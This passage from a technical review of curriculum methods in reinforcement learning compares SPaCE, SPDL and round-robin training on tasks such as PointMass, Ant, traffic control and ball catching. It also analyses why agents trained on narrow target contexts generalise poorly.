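| Ant | goal position, and which leg (if any) is immobilised | about 10 times faster | same |
| BallCatching | the ball's distance and target position | at least 10 times faster | same |
| Mazes | the layout of a 5 × 5 maze | 10 episodes, against several hundred | both solve them |
| PointMass | gate position, gate width, friction | about twice as fast | SPaCE clearly higher |

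On the first three tasks, training order affected how quickly the agent learned but not how well it did in the end. PointMass was the exception, perhaps because its agents can get stuck in front of the wall.

The size of the speed-ups is hard to judge. Eimer and colleagues write that SPaCE needed only 1,000 steps on Ant, but a single Ant episode can last about that long, so these are probably not individual simulator steps. The maze result is also surprising, because an agent can see at most ten of the 100 training mazes in ten episodes. Either very similar movements solve most of the mazes, or an "episode" here covers more than one attempt.

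SPaCE's advantage seems to come from helping agents learn the training set rather than from better generalisation. Eimer and colleagues found training and test results so similar that they reported only the test results. If agents do about as well on new instances as on their training instances under both methods, then SPaCE's improvement on the training set carries over to new instances. The similarity also means that 100 uniform random draws gave good average coverage, despite leaving gaps.

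Average scores can hide failures on individual instances. In the 2020 PointMass experiment, SPaCE averaged about 6 points out of 10 while round robin stayed below 4, but Eimer and colleagues found that the SPaCE agent never did well on some test instances and even got worse on them over time. They think the training set represented these instances poorly. If so, changing the training order alone would not have fixed the problem.

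### Two unrelated orders with the same result

To test whether the value function was necessary, Eimer and colleagues built a variant called cSPaCE. It grows the training set the same way but adds the instances whose contexts are closest to the current set by straight-line distance. On PointMass, SPaCE and cSPaCE reached the same reward at about the same speed, and both beat round robin.

SPaCE and cSPaCE did this with very different orders. Eimer and colleagues compared the orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of instances, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was −0.04, so the two methods put 48% of pairs in the same order, about what chance would give. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because each method followed nearly the same order for every seed, with correlations to its own average order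 of at least 0.989 for SPaCE and 0.938 for cSPaCE. Neither order went from easy to hard along any single context number.

On Ant, even SPaCE's orders varied a lot, with correlations to the average order ranging from 0.14 to 0.52. All ten runs still learned much faster than round robin. Eimer and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't need an optimal curriculum, and that many different ones can be good enough.

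The settings didn't make much difference to the final PointMass reward either. Eimer and colleagues tried 16 combinations, with κ from 1 to 32 and η from 5% to 40%. Average rewards ranged from 3.7 to 5.5, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.3 and no clear trend. With κ = 32, all 100 instances are in the set after four enlargements, which leaves little room for a carefully chosen order. The average reward over the four values of η was still 4.7, compared with 4.95 for κ = 1. But growth can be too fast, as learning slowed visibly when the set grew by multiplication instead of by a fixed number.

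These results suggest that the benefit comes mostly from starting with a few instances and adding more gradually. Both methods do this, and both change the training set smoothly, moving it an average distance of 4.7% between rounds for SPaCE and 5.6% for cSPaCE. A useful control would grow the set at the same pace but add instances at random. If that did as well as SPaCE, the scores would be unnecessary. Eimer and colleagues did not include this control, so their comparison with round robin can't separate the effect of order from that of a small starting set.

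A bad order can do harm. When Tzannetos and colleagues always favoured hard PointMass instances, their agents did far worse than with random selection. Eimer and colleagues tested VDS, a method for tasks that differ only in their goal, which picks goals on which several value estimates disagree. On Ant, VDS ignored the immobilised leg, so it treated all instances with the same goal as identical. It failed to learn, while its own round-robin baseline kept improving.

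### Larger sets and the method's limits

Eimer and colleagues also trained SPaCE agents on sets of 25 to 1,600 instances. Test performance was visibly worse with 25 and 50 instances. With 100 or more it was about the same, rising slightly at 200 and then dropping slightly. In a space with three context numbers, going from 100 to 1,600 instances can reduce the largest distance from any context to its nearest training instance by about 60%, but the extra coverage didn't help.

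They suggest several explanations. The network may have been too small to use the extra instances, or 100 may already have been enough. With κ = 1, a larger set also takes longer to bring in, since 1,600 instances need 1,599 enlargements. A large set also already contains small steps between instances, so ordering them carefully may help less. If this last explanation is right, SPaCE's lead over round robin should shrink as the set grows, but the experiment can't confirm this because it varied the set size only for SPaCE.

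According to Eimer and colleagues, SPaCE suits tasks where the context strongly affects the right policy but the instances still share some structure. If the instances are nearly identical, order makes little difference, and if they are very different, preliminary experiments showed that SPaCE needs more of them before it speeds up learning. SPaCE works only with a finite set, and Eimer and colleagues recommend other methods for anyone with an instance generator or a lot of expert knowledge. Performance on a few PointMass instances also got worse during training, under both SPaCE and round robin.

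### Later tests of SPaCE

Two 2025 papers by other researchers used SPaCE as a baseline, but they compared it with random sampling from a continuous range instead of round robin on a fixed set. In *cMALC-D*, Satheesh, Powell and Wei (2025) trained agents to control traffic lights on simulated road networks from two Chinese cities. The context described the vehicles, including their size, top speed and braking. The table gives the average test reward over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

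| Road network | SPaCE | Random sampling | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, 1 × 3 | 26.89 (0.43) | 27.55 (0.41) | 27.56 (0.46) |
| Hangzhou | 172.90 (1.05) | 168.53 (1.44) | 164.04 (2.68) |
| Jinan, 3 × 4 | 114.47 (1.64) | 112.38 (1.52) | 115.77 (2.44) |

SPaCE beat random sampling on two networks and lost to it on the third. On both Jinan networks, agents trained in a single environment had a higher average than agents trained with SPaCE or random sampling, although on the larger network their lead over SPaCE is within the spread between runs. Satheesh and colleagues argue that value estimates are unreliable when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. This would particularly affect SPaCE, because its score is the difference between two such estimates.

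The other paper, *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, used the size of the disturbance a policy must withstand as the context. SPaCE did better than random sampling at every noise level on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper, but worse at most levels on HalfCheetah. Its scores on Walker2d and Hopper were mostly close to those of an ordinary agent trained without disturbances. This suggests that random sampling did badly on those two robots. The results give little evidence that SPaCE's curriculum taught the agent to withstand disturbances.

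### Giving more practice to poorly solved instances

A designer can also keep every instance available from the start and vary how often the agent practises each one. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for factory vehicles that carry goods between workstations. The policy assigns transport jobs to vehicles as the jobs arrive. It should finish all jobs as early as possible while keeping the average delay below 50. The training set has only eight instances.

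Their algorithm creates 256 slightly altered copies of the policy in each generation, tests each copy on one instance and moves the policy towards the copies that did well. An adaptive instance sampler chooses the instance for each test. For an instance with past rewards J₁, …, J_n, it calculates

$$u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J_{\max}-J_i}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}},$$

where J_max and J_min are the best and worst rewards so far on that instance. The result is 0 for a reward equal to the best so far and 1 for one equal to the worst, averaged over all attempts. The sampler then adds a bonus for instances that it has rarely chosen, and turns the totals into probabilities.

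The reward here is the negative of the finishing time. If an instance has produced rewards of −1,900, −1,850 and −1,800, its u is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Another result of −1,900 raises u to 0.625, so the instance gets more practice. SPaCE gives an instance less practice when its value falls. The formula for u rescales rewards for each instance, so differences in reward scale don't affect it.

The formula measures performance against the instance's own history, not against the best possible result. If nine attempts give −1,900 and the tenth gives −1,800, u is 0.9. A high u can therefore mean that the policy usually does badly or that it has just improved.

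Hu and colleagues tested the sampler by replacing it with either equal shares for all eight instances, which is close to round robin, or random selection. They repeated this with four ways of ranking the copies of the policy. The table shows how often the trained policy met the delay limit on eight test instances.

| Ranking of policy copies | Adaptive sampler | Equal shares | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
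| Their full method | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| Weighted sum of reward and penalty | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Rank by reward | 93% | 91% | 82% |
| Raw reward | 82% | 80% | 82% |

With the full method, the adaptive sampler gained five points over equal shares, but with the other rankings it gained two points or less. Adding it to five other reinforcement learning algorithms made all of them worse. PPO, for example, fell from 59% to 56%, and RCPOM, an algorithm designed for tasks with constraints, fell from 63% to 52%. This may be because the full method compares only copies tested on the same instance, whereas the other algorithms combine rewards from all instances in a single update. Extra practice on one instance could then shift the policy toward that instance at the expense of the others.

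The test instances were also slightly altered versions of the training instances, so the training set covered them well. When Hu and colleagues removed one training instance and tested the policy on it, the policy's average finishing time rose from 1,798 to 1,914 and its average delay rose from 29.5 to 54, above the limit. A simple fixed rule for assigning jobs finished sooner, in 1,869, but with an even longer delay. The sampler can only change how often the agent practises the instances in the set, so it can't make up for a missing one.

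## What did a direct comparison of a target curriculum and a covering set show?

SPDL trains towards the instances a designer cares about most, while SPaCE and round robin work through a fixed set without information about which instances those are. Eimer and colleagues compared the three methods on PointMass. SPDL performed worst of the three on test instances from the whole instance space and best on hard instances from its usual target.

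All the agents learned with TRPO, a close relative of PPO that limits how much each update can change the policy. They also used the same network, which had 21 hidden layers, unusually deep for such a small task.

### A target in the corner of the instance space

Eimer and colleagues sampled 100 training and 100 test instances of PointMass from each of two distributions. They drew the covering set uniformly over the full ranges and the hard set from the narrow normal distributions that Klink and colleagues used as SPDL's target.

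| Context number | Full range | Target mean (s.d.) | Within 3 s.d. and in range | Share of full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate position | −4 to 4 | 2.5 (0.004) | 2.488 to 2.512 | 0.0030 |
| Gate width | 0.5 to 8 | 0.5 (0.00375) | 0.5 to 0.51125 | 0.0015 |
| Friction | 0 to 4 | 0 (0.002) | 0 to 0.006 | 0.0015 |

Multiplying the three shares gives 6.75 × 10⁻⁹, the fraction of the instance space that this part of the target fills. The chance that a covering set of 100 includes an instance there is about one in 1.5 million, and a designer would need roughly 150 million uniform draws to expect one. Under the much looser definition of "near" used earlier, which about one uniform draw in 1,920 meets, the chance is still only about 5%.

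The target also sits at the lower limit of two ranges, 0.5 for gate width and 0 for friction, so training instances can lie on only one side of it in those two dimensions. If distance is the largest difference on any rescaled context number, the nearest of 100 uniform draws is typically about 0.15 from the target, compared with 0.095 from a point in the middle of the space. A distance of 0.15 allows differences of up to 1.2 units in gate position, 1.1 in width and 0.6 in friction.

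The hard instances, by contrast, are almost identical. Their gates are 0.5 wide and the gate centres differ by at most about 0.024, so the openings overlap almost completely. One path through the middle solves every instance, and a set of 100 is effectively one instance repeated 100 times.

### Opposite rankings on the two tests

On the uniform test, the SPDL agent learned much more slowly than the round-robin agent and ended with a lower reward. SPaCE did best. Eimer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained towards hard instances won't necessarily generalise well to the whole space.

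On the hard test, SPDL trailed both other methods for about the first 200,000 steps and then overtook them. Eimer and colleagues attribute the slow start to the time SPDL spends on easier instances. Much of that delay came from the choice of settings. Eimer and colleagues reused Klink and colleagues' settings for TRPO, which keep α, the weight on the target, at zero for the first 70 iterations of 2,048 steps each. The target therefore had no influence on the curriculum for about the first 143,000 steps. With PPO, Klink and colleagues used only 10 such iterations.

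SPDL beat SPaCE and round robin on the hard test, but the paper is unclear about which 100 instances those two methods trained on. It says that round robin "focuses on the whole target distribution from the beginning", which suggests the hard set, but also that both methods "still try to cover the entire instance space", which suggests the covering set.

If both trained on the hard set, they were in effect training only on the target, so the order of the instances could hardly matter. In that case, their early lead may have come from agents that stopped just short of the wall for a quick, modest reward, and SPDL's later win would largely repeat Klink and colleagues' result with PPO.

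If the two agents that SPDL beat were trained on the covering set, they had almost certainly never practised anything close to the target. An earlier experiment suggests that such agents would struggle there. Eimer and colleagues examined their 2020 SPaCE agent, which had also trained on 100 uniform draws, and found that the test instances it did badly on all had low friction and lay on the fringes of the instance space, in the same region as the hard target.

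SPDL's win is believable with both sets. With the hard set, it shows that practice on easier gates helps an agent learn a difficult one. The win with the covering set is less surprising, since it shows that an agent does better on a difficult gate if its training leads up to that gate.

Eimer and colleagues write in their abstract that SPaCE learns up to ten times faster than approaches such as round robin or SPDL. In their results, the tenfold speed-ups are over round robin, on Ant and BallCatching. They ran SPDL only on PointMass and did not quantify SPaCE's speed-up over it.

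### Does the SPDL agent fail off target?

In the appendix, Eimer and colleagues go further and write that the SPDL agent can solve only "a few hard instances with very little variation" and will fail on instances that don't closely match its target. But they plotted the rewards of the agent from this experiment only on hard instances, so the support for this claim has to come from the uniform test.

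Whether the uniform test supports it depends on SPDL's target there, which the paper also leaves unclear. When describing the baselines, Eimer and colleagues say they gave SPDL the distribution of their training and test sets so that it would focus on the centre. For the uniform test, this suggests a broad target around a gate 4.25 wide at position 0, with friction 2. When describing the results, however, they say they used Klink and colleagues' implementation and hyperparameters, and they attribute SPDL's low score to its focus on hard instances, which suggests the narrow target.

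If the target was narrow, the low score is evidence that SPDL agents do poorly away from it. If the target was broad, the result isn't evidence about narrow targets, and SPDL must have lost to round robin for some other reason. That is possible, since SPDL also did worse than random sampling in most of Romac and colleagues' experiments, where the target was broad.

Even a narrow target doesn't fully explain the slow learning. In Klink and colleagues' settings, the starting distribution is centred on the middle of each of the three ranges, with a standard deviation of a quarter of that range. While α is zero, SPDL trains on instances from this region and shifts towards those with higher returns. During this time the agent should have been learning to pass wide gates, which make up much of the uniform test.

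An average over the whole space is also a poor test of the claim. An agent that had learned to cross the wall only at x = 2.5, but could steer equally well at any friction, would pass every gate whose opening includes that point, or about 43% of uniformly drawn instances. Its average might look respectable even though it had learned nothing about gates elsewhere.

A direct test would start from the target and change one context number at a time. For example, the gate position could move from 2.5 to 2.4, then to 2, 1 and 0, with reward plotted against distance from the target. This would show whether performance collapses immediately or declines gradually, and whether position or friction matters more. The test would need more episodes with the finished agent but no extra training.

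### What else differed between the methods

The 2020 paper compared SPaCE with the published SPDL results instead of running SPDL again. SPaCE reached a reward of about 6 within 200 iterations. SPDL took about 400 iterations to reach 6 but climbed to about 9 by iteration 1,000. Eimer and colleagues pointed out that the learning algorithms differed (PPO for SPaCE, TRPO for SPDL) and that SPDL could sample freely while SPaCE had 100 instances. The tests also differed, with SPaCE's reward averaged over the whole instance space and SPDL's measured on the hard target. The 2021 comparison used the same learning algorithm and tests for every method, but three differences remained.

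SPDL could draw a new instance for every episode. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so SPDL could train on at least 10,000 instances in a million steps, while round robin repeats each of its 100 instances at least 100 times. Having more instances is hardly a disadvantage, so it is unlikely to explain why SPDL did worse than round robin on the uniform test.

An unlimited supply of instances is also not enough to explain SPDL's win on the hard test. More uniform draws would almost never land on the target, and more draws from the target would be near-copies of the same instance. Klink and colleagues' uniform-sampling agents also had an unlimited supply and still did badly on the target. A generator probably helps SPDL mainly by providing intermediate gates, each a little narrower or closer to the target than the last, and a set of 100 has few of these.

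If SPaCE and round robin trained on the covering set, only SPDL's training used information about which instances would be in the hard test. The other methods could have used it too if a few of the 100 covering instances had been replaced with copies of the target. This baseline would show whether SPDL's gradual approach is needed, or whether some practice on the target alongside varied easier gates is enough.

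Eimer and colleagues point out that someone has to work out which instances SPDL should focus on. Their plot leaves out this effort, and they say that including it would move SPDL's learning curve further to the right. That is fair when finding the target takes real work, but not when the target is simply the job the agent has to do. There is also no obvious way to convert an expert's hours into simulator steps.

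They also say that an expert sets the difficulty level for SPDL in advance, which overstates the expert's role in a self-paced curriculum. The expert does have to supply a starting distribution, but here it was a broad one in the middle of the space, and choosing it takes little knowledge of which contexts are easy.

The curves also leave out the effort spent on tuning. Klink and colleagues chose the curriculum's speed setting, ζ, with a grid search on PointMass with the hard target. Eimer and colleagues reused those settings, so SPDL was already tuned for the hard test but not for the uniform test.

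### The same 100 instances for every method

Tzannetos and colleagues removed two of these differences in 2023, when they tested ProCuRL alongside SPDL and SPaCE. Every method chose from the same pool of 100 uniformly drawn PointMass instances, and the goal was always a high average reward over that pool. They adapted SPDL to select from the pool instead of generating instances.

| Method | 250,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps |
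|---|---|---|---|
| SPDL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Random selection | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| SPaCE | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| SPaCE variant with the whole pool available | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

SPDL has the highest average here and SPaCE the lowest, the reverse of the result in Eimer and colleagues' uniform test. The final ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals at a million steps all overlap, extending 0.15 to 0.19 on either side of each average. SPaCE's slow start is clearer, because its interval at 250,000 steps lies below those of both SPDL and random selection.

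The SPaCE variant samples from the whole pool from the start and favours instances whose value estimates have just risen. It did better than standard SPaCE on average, so the small starting set may partly explain standard SPaCE's weaker results. The same pattern appeared on the grid puzzle, where SPaCE reached 0.30, the variant 0.50, random selection 0.64 and SPDL 0.69.

These results suggest that SPDL doesn't have to perform worse than an arbitrary order when both have the same instances and the same goal. They don't show that Eimer and colleagues' result was wrong, because Tzannetos and colleagues used a success-only reward, PPO instead of TRPO, and a later version of SPDL. They also measured performance on the training pool, so their scores are weak evidence of performance on new instances.

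### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the target and the curriculum independently. One pair of agents would have the narrow target and the other a broad target that covers the instance space. Within each pair, one agent would follow a self-paced curriculum and the other would train on its target distribution from the start. The experiment would use the same generator, learning algorithm and number of steps for all four agents and evaluate each on both tests.

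Klink and colleagues' PPO results already provide three of the eight scores, because uniform sampling amounts to training on a broad target without a curriculum.

| Training | Hard test | Uniform test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target, no curriculum | 2.46 | not measured |
| Narrow target, SPDL | 9.35 | not measured |
| Broad target, no curriculum | 0.53 | not measured |
| Broad target, SPDL | not measured | not measured |

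The scores in the uniform column would settle most of the argument. If both narrow-target agents did badly and both broad-target agents did well, the narrow target would be the problem. If SPDL did badly with either target, the curriculum would be the problem, perhaps because its normal distribution gives too little practice near the edges of the space. SPDL's narrow-target agent practises many other gates on its way to the target, so if it scored higher on the uniform test than the other narrow-target agent, it would have kept some of those skills.

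To measure the effect of supply, the experimenters could repeat all four runs with a fixed pool of instances. The pool would have to include wider gates as well as the target, because 100 draws from the narrow target alone would give SPDL no easier instances to start from. Round robin and SPaCE could use the same pool, so that all the methods could be compared.

A 2024 study by Tzannetos and colleagues comes closest to this design so far. They compared SPDL, uniform sampling, sampling from the target alone and several other curricula on targets of different shapes. Two of the targets were in PointMass, one a single instance and the other a pair of narrow gates near opposite ends of the wall. A third was uniform over Romac and colleagues' stump course, so the broadest target was also in a different task. They tested each agent only on its own target distribution. Testing the PointMass agents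 on uniformly drawn instances as well would have shown how well each one performed off target.

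## Why does an agent trained on a narrow target fail on nearby instances?

Eimer and colleagues' PointMass comparison doesn't establish whether their SPDL agent fails just outside its target, but there are good reasons to expect it to. The training objective doesn't penalise such failures. The network can't learn from a context that hardly varies, and later training can overwrite skills from earlier in the curriculum. In some tasks, the best behaviour also changes sharply between similar contexts. Experiments on other tasks suggest how much each cause matters.

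### Failure off target costs nothing

By the end of its curriculum, SPDL trains on the target distribution alone. Two policies could do equally well on every PointMass instance within 10 standard deviations of the target, while everywhere else one earns 100 points per episode and the other earns none. Their average returns under the target distribution would differ by less than 10⁻²⁰, so training would not favor the first.

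This explains why an agent's failures off target can go uncorrected, but not why they happen. The skill that gets the mass through the target gate might also work on other gates.

An unbalanced objective can also encourage an agent to ignore the context. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, analyses a one-step task with two contexts and two actions. If one context comes up 95% of the time and a correct choice earns 1 point, an agent that picks the best action for that context, whichever context it is in, already averages 0.95.

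The paper proves that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, learns to use the context if training is balanced enough between the two contexts. If training is too unbalanced, the agent develops a general preference for one action and does poorly outside its training distribution. A narrow target is the extreme case, in which the agent practises one context almost exclusively.

### A constant input teaches no response

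A hypothetical, simplified controller illustrates what goes wrong inside the policy. Suppose the mass is moving towards the wall at speed 1 and the controller only has to hold that speed. It applies an average force of F = b + kf, where f is the friction and training sets b and k. Acceleration is the force minus the product of friction and velocity, so the right force is F = f for every value of f, which requires b = 0 and k = 1.

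During training, the agent adds random noise with variance σ² to the force. A policy-gradient method then changes k in proportion to the return multiplied by

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial k}=\frac{f\,(a-b-kf)}{\sigma^2},$$

where a is the force actually applied. At f = 0 this is zero, whatever the agent does and whatever reward it gets. Training can still find the right b, but k keeps its starting value. Friction in the PointMass target isn't always exactly zero, but it averages only about 0.0016, compared with 2 under uniform sampling. The factor f in the gradient is therefore about 1,250 times smaller.

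If k started at 0.2, the controller would be perfect at zero friction. At friction f, the speed after t units of time would be 0.2 + 0.8e^(−ft), so after one unit it would be 0.92 at friction 0.1, 0.49 at friction 1 and 0.21 at friction 4. Performance declines gradually with distance from the target, so an untrained weight doesn't necessarily cause immediate failure.

A neural network that takes raw friction as an input has the same problem in its first layer, because the gradient of every weight on that input has the friction value f as a factor. Training still changes the later layers, which may alter the network's response to friction by accident.

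The gate's position is also constant, but not zero. Suppose another controller aims to cross the wall at x = b + wg, where g is the gate's position. The correct values are b = 0 and w = 1, but with g fixed at 2.5, any pair with b + 2.5w = 2.5 does equally well. One such pair is b = 2.5 and w = 0, which aims at 2.5 wherever the gate is.

The values of w and b that training finds depend on details unrelated to the task. If both start at 0 and training reduces the squared error in small steps, they end at about w = 0.86 and b = 0.34. That controller still gets through a gate 0.5 wide centred at 1, but not one centred at 0. If the designer had shifted the input so that 2.5 became 0, w would never change, and the controller would miss every gate centred more than 0.25 from the target. Biedenkapp says the field still lacks network designs and learning rules that use context directly.

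### Varying the context by 0.1

In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar ran the experiments closest to this illustration. They trained agents on a single context and tested them on a range of values around it, giving the agents the context as an input. For comparison, they trained other agents on contexts shifted by 0.1 from the original.

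In the simplest task, a point moves on a plane, and two context numbers give the direction it should go. The training context was (0, 0), where every reward is zero, so the agent had nothing to learn from. Agents trained with context shifts of 0.1 did much better across the range of contexts. This small shift was enough because the best action depends only on the signs of the two numbers, so contexts just off zero have the same best actions as contexts close to 1.

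A harder task used HalfCheetah with a target speed as the context. Agents trained only at a target speed of 2 did worse at target speeds between 0 and 2. Agents trained with shifts of 0.1 did nearly as well across that range as at the original speed. Above 2.6, however, the agents trained at the single speed did best.

Chapman and colleagues also developed a method that collects no data from other contexts. For each recorded step, it uses the simulator's equations to calculate how the next state and the reward would have changed if the context had been slightly different. The agent then trains on these altered records. On HalfCheetah, this worked about as well as training on data from contexts that were actually shifted.

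They show that, in a simplified supervised setting, this method approximately penalises any difference between the true and learned rates of change with context. In the friction example, it would supply the missing information about k.

These results support the idea that narrow training fails because the agent never learns how to respond to the context. But both remedies also reward the agent for doing well on neighbouring contexts, so the experiments can't determine whether narrow training fails because the agent lacks information or because it lacks incentive.

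### Skills left over from earlier stages

An SPDL agent has an advantage over agents trained on one context because it practises many other instances before reaching the target. In the friction example, early training at friction around 2 could bring k close to 1. As the curriculum moves towards zero friction, the gradient on k vanishes, which would prevent a new agent from learning k but lets this one keep the value it has already learned.

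A larger network uses most of the same weights for every instance, so weight changes that help the agent with the narrow gate can make it worse at wider ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Eimer and colleagues counted the PointMass instances on which performance first improved and then declined. They found 8 out of 100 with SPaCE and 6 with round robin, a difference small enough to be chance. When only the goal varied, they found 4. Those declines began after learning had stalled on all instances, so stopping training earlier would have avoided them.

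They chose PointMass for this check because the extremes of its context ranges require very different behaviour. They attribute the declines to forgetting because performance should otherwise have stayed constant or improved, and because slightly fewer instances declined when only the goal varied, although that difference was not significant. They don't say how large a drop had to be to count as a decline, so some of the cases may be ordinary fluctuations.

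These counts don't measure how much an SPDL agent forgets, because they come from agents trained on a covering set. Round robin returns to every instance in each cycle, and SPaCE is designed to bring in the whole set eventually, so these agents got worse on instances they were still practising or would practise again. A curriculum that narrows onto one gate stops producing wide gates. The agent then has no chance to relearn a skill it has lost, and forgetting could be much worse.

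Li and colleagues' robot is a closer comparison. It lost its low-speed skills when the hand-made schedule introduced high speeds, but even that schedule kept low speeds in training.

To find out whether an agent trained with SPDL forgot the wide gates or never learned them, researchers could save copies of it throughout training and test each copy on those gates. Scores that rose and later fell would mean the agent forgot, while scores that never rose would mean it hadn't learned them.

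### When similar contexts need different behaviour

Benjamins and colleagues prove that for any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both or the best action differs in at least one state. In PointMass, it differs at the starting position, where the agent should push to one side if the gate is at 2.5 and to the other if it is at −2.5. An agent trained in only one context cannot discover where the best actions differ.

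Conflicts are especially harmful when a small change in context reverses the right action. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* gives the example of a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls in the opposite direction. Its Actuator Inversion Benchmark includes tasks where a simulated robot's controls are sometimes reversed or swapped, and tasks where only ordinary physical settings vary.

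In each task, agents trained on 20 contexts and were tested on those and on two other sets, one inside the training range and one outside it. The table gives the average score across all three sets, where higher is better and the maximum is 1.

| Agent | One policy can serve all contexts | Contexts need incompatible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the context | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Receives the context as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.74 |

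Seeing the context made no difference to the average in the first group of tasks but a large difference in the second. The agents that used it successfully had practised with different settings of the controls. An agent trained on one setting would also see the context but never have needed it, so it would probably do no better than the agents that couldn't see it.

Chapman and colleagues' method for simulating nearby contexts wouldn't help with a reversed control. The method relies on smooth changes, and a switch between two settings has no rate of change to calculate.

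Sharp changes of this kind are probably not the main problem in PointMass. The best crossing point moves smoothly with the gate, and Eimer and colleagues note that friction changes how much force the agent needs but not its direction. However, the result of a fixed policy does change sharply. An agent that always crosses at 2.5 succeeds at the target gate but crashes if the gate moves by about 3% of its range.

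### How performance changes with distance

The most detailed measurements on racing cars come from Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*. They trained agents in the game Gran Turismo 7 and recorded how often the agents completed a lap. In one experiment, they varied the engine power and mass of a single car. In another, they trained agents on about 400 typical cars and tested them on about 100 unusual ones, including a racing kart and a pickup truck.

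The table combines their results with Pendulum results from Benjamins and colleagues and HalfCheetah results from Chapman and colleagues. The Pendulum and racing agents in the table couldn't see the context.

| Task and context | Trained on | Tested on | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, speed limit | default | 0.1 to 2.2 times default | poor below about 0.7, then abruptly better |
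| Pendulum, rod length | default | 0.1 to 2.2 times default | smoother decline towards both extremes |
| Pendulum, starting angle and speed | default | 0.1 to 2.2 times default | little change |
| HalfCheetah, target speed | 2 | 0 to above 2.6 | decline between 2 and 0 |
| Racing, power and mass | 75% to 125% of default | 50% to 150% of default | laps completed: 99.7% to 98.8% |
| Racing, Grand Valley track | typical cars | unusual cars | laps completed: 100% to 95.2% |
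| Racing, Nürburgring track | typical cars | unusual cars | laps completed: 95.9% to 81.9% |
| Racing, Catalunya track | typical cars | unusual cars | no change from 100% |

No single rate of decline fits these results. The distance between two context values can be a poor guide to how different the tasks are. In Pendulum, for example, the effect of a given torque is inversely proportional to the square of the rod's length, so halving the length quadruples that effect. The abrupt change at 0.7 times the default speed limit also doesn't fit MBTL's assumption that performance falls at a constant rate with distance.

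The racing agents trained on a much broader range than the SPDL target, so their results show how well agents extrapolate from varied training, not from a single instance.

Giving the racing agents the true context didn't reliably help them complete laps in unusual cars. On Grand Valley, agents with the context completed laps with all the typical cars but only 90.9% of the unusual ones, a larger drop than for agents without it. On Catalunya, their completion rate fell from 100% to 85.3%, while agents without the context stayed at 100%. On the Nürburgring, the context helped, with a completion rate of 89.6% compared with 81.9% without it. These averages cover only three training runs, but they fit the idea that networks can respond unreliably to unusual context values.

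Grooten and colleagues' own method, SPARC, infers the context from the last 50 observations and actions, so the agent can notice a change through its effect on the car even if no context number describes it. SPARC completed laps with 98.1%, 89.0% and 100% of the unusual cars on Grand Valley, the Nürburgring and Catalunya. When a game update subtly changed the physics, completion with familiar cars on Grand Valley fell from 100% to 89.1% for agents without context or history, but only to 98.3% for SPARC.

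### When narrow training was enough

Training on nearby contexts didn't always help. In Chapman and colleagues' version of Pendulum, agents trained on one context did about as well as the others when the rod's length changed, and did best when its mass rose above about 1.6 times the training value. Single-context agents also did best when gravity changed in the same study's version of CartPole. Their performance may still have varied as these contexts changed.

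Benjamins and colleagues also got an unexpected result in CartPole when they varied the pole's length and the time between control updates. They had expected broader training to generalise further, but agents with access to context information had their clearest advantage at long intervals after training on the narrowest of three context sets. The paper describes this information as pole length and gravity, although gravity didn't vary in this test, so it's unclear whether the agents could see the update interval.

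In another test, where pole length and gravity varied together, agents without the context did much better than in the first test. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancelled out, because a longer pole falls more slowly and stronger gravity makes it fall faster. Two contexts can therefore be far apart numerically and still require much the same behaviour.

Transfer seems most likely when the agent can correct for a change by watching its effects. A driver in a heavier car can notice the slower acceleration and adjust. A robot can't infer a new target speed this way, because its movements don't reveal how fast the designer wants it to run. That information has to come from the context or the reward, and a trained policy doesn't normally receive the reward as an input.

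Feedback can't always correct for a change in context. In Benjamins and colleagues' Pendulum, the policy failed over parts of the gravity range, and in Chapman and colleagues' version, agents trained on one context did worse than the other agents when gravity changed. With limited torque, stronger gravity may require a different sequence of swings rather than a small correction to the old one.

For PointMass, this suggests a narrow-target agent should cope better with a change in friction than in gate position. Friction affects the mass's velocity, which the agent observes at every step. The gate's position appears only in the context, and the agent's other observations don't reveal it before the agent hits the wall.

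## Can a self-paced curriculum be given a broad target instead of a narrow one?

If an SPDL agent performs badly away from its target, the cause could be the curriculum or the target its designer chose. Giving the same curriculum a broad target helps to tell which. Klink and colleagues did this in 2020 with a ball-catching task, and later methods replaced the parts of SPDL that work poorly with broad targets.

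### Catching balls thrown in many directions

A simulated robot arm has to catch a ball thrown towards it. Two of the three context numbers, an angle and a radius, set where the ball crosses the plane in which the arm moves. The third is the distance of the throw. The policy doesn't receive the context, because the ball's starting position and velocity already reveal it.

A catch earns 50 points, adjusted for how well the hand lines up with the ball's path. Otherwise the robot gets 0.275 points per step, minus a small penalty for effort, so a robot that never catches anything still scores some points.

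The target is a normal distribution whose standard deviations are 68%, 76% and 31% of the three ranges. SPDL also started from this broad distribution, so nobody had to mark the easy throws in advance. The initial policy helped by holding the arm still, which caught balls aimed straight at the hand. SPDL first narrowed its training to those throws and then widened it towards the target.

The table gives average final rewards over 20 runs. "Easy start" means an expert also centred the starting distribution on the throws the initial policy could catch.

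| Training method | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| SPDL | 47.0 | 53.9 |
| SPDL, easy start | 43.3 | 49.3 |
| GoalGAN | 42.5 | 42.6 |
| GoalGAN, easy start | 45.8 | 45.9 |
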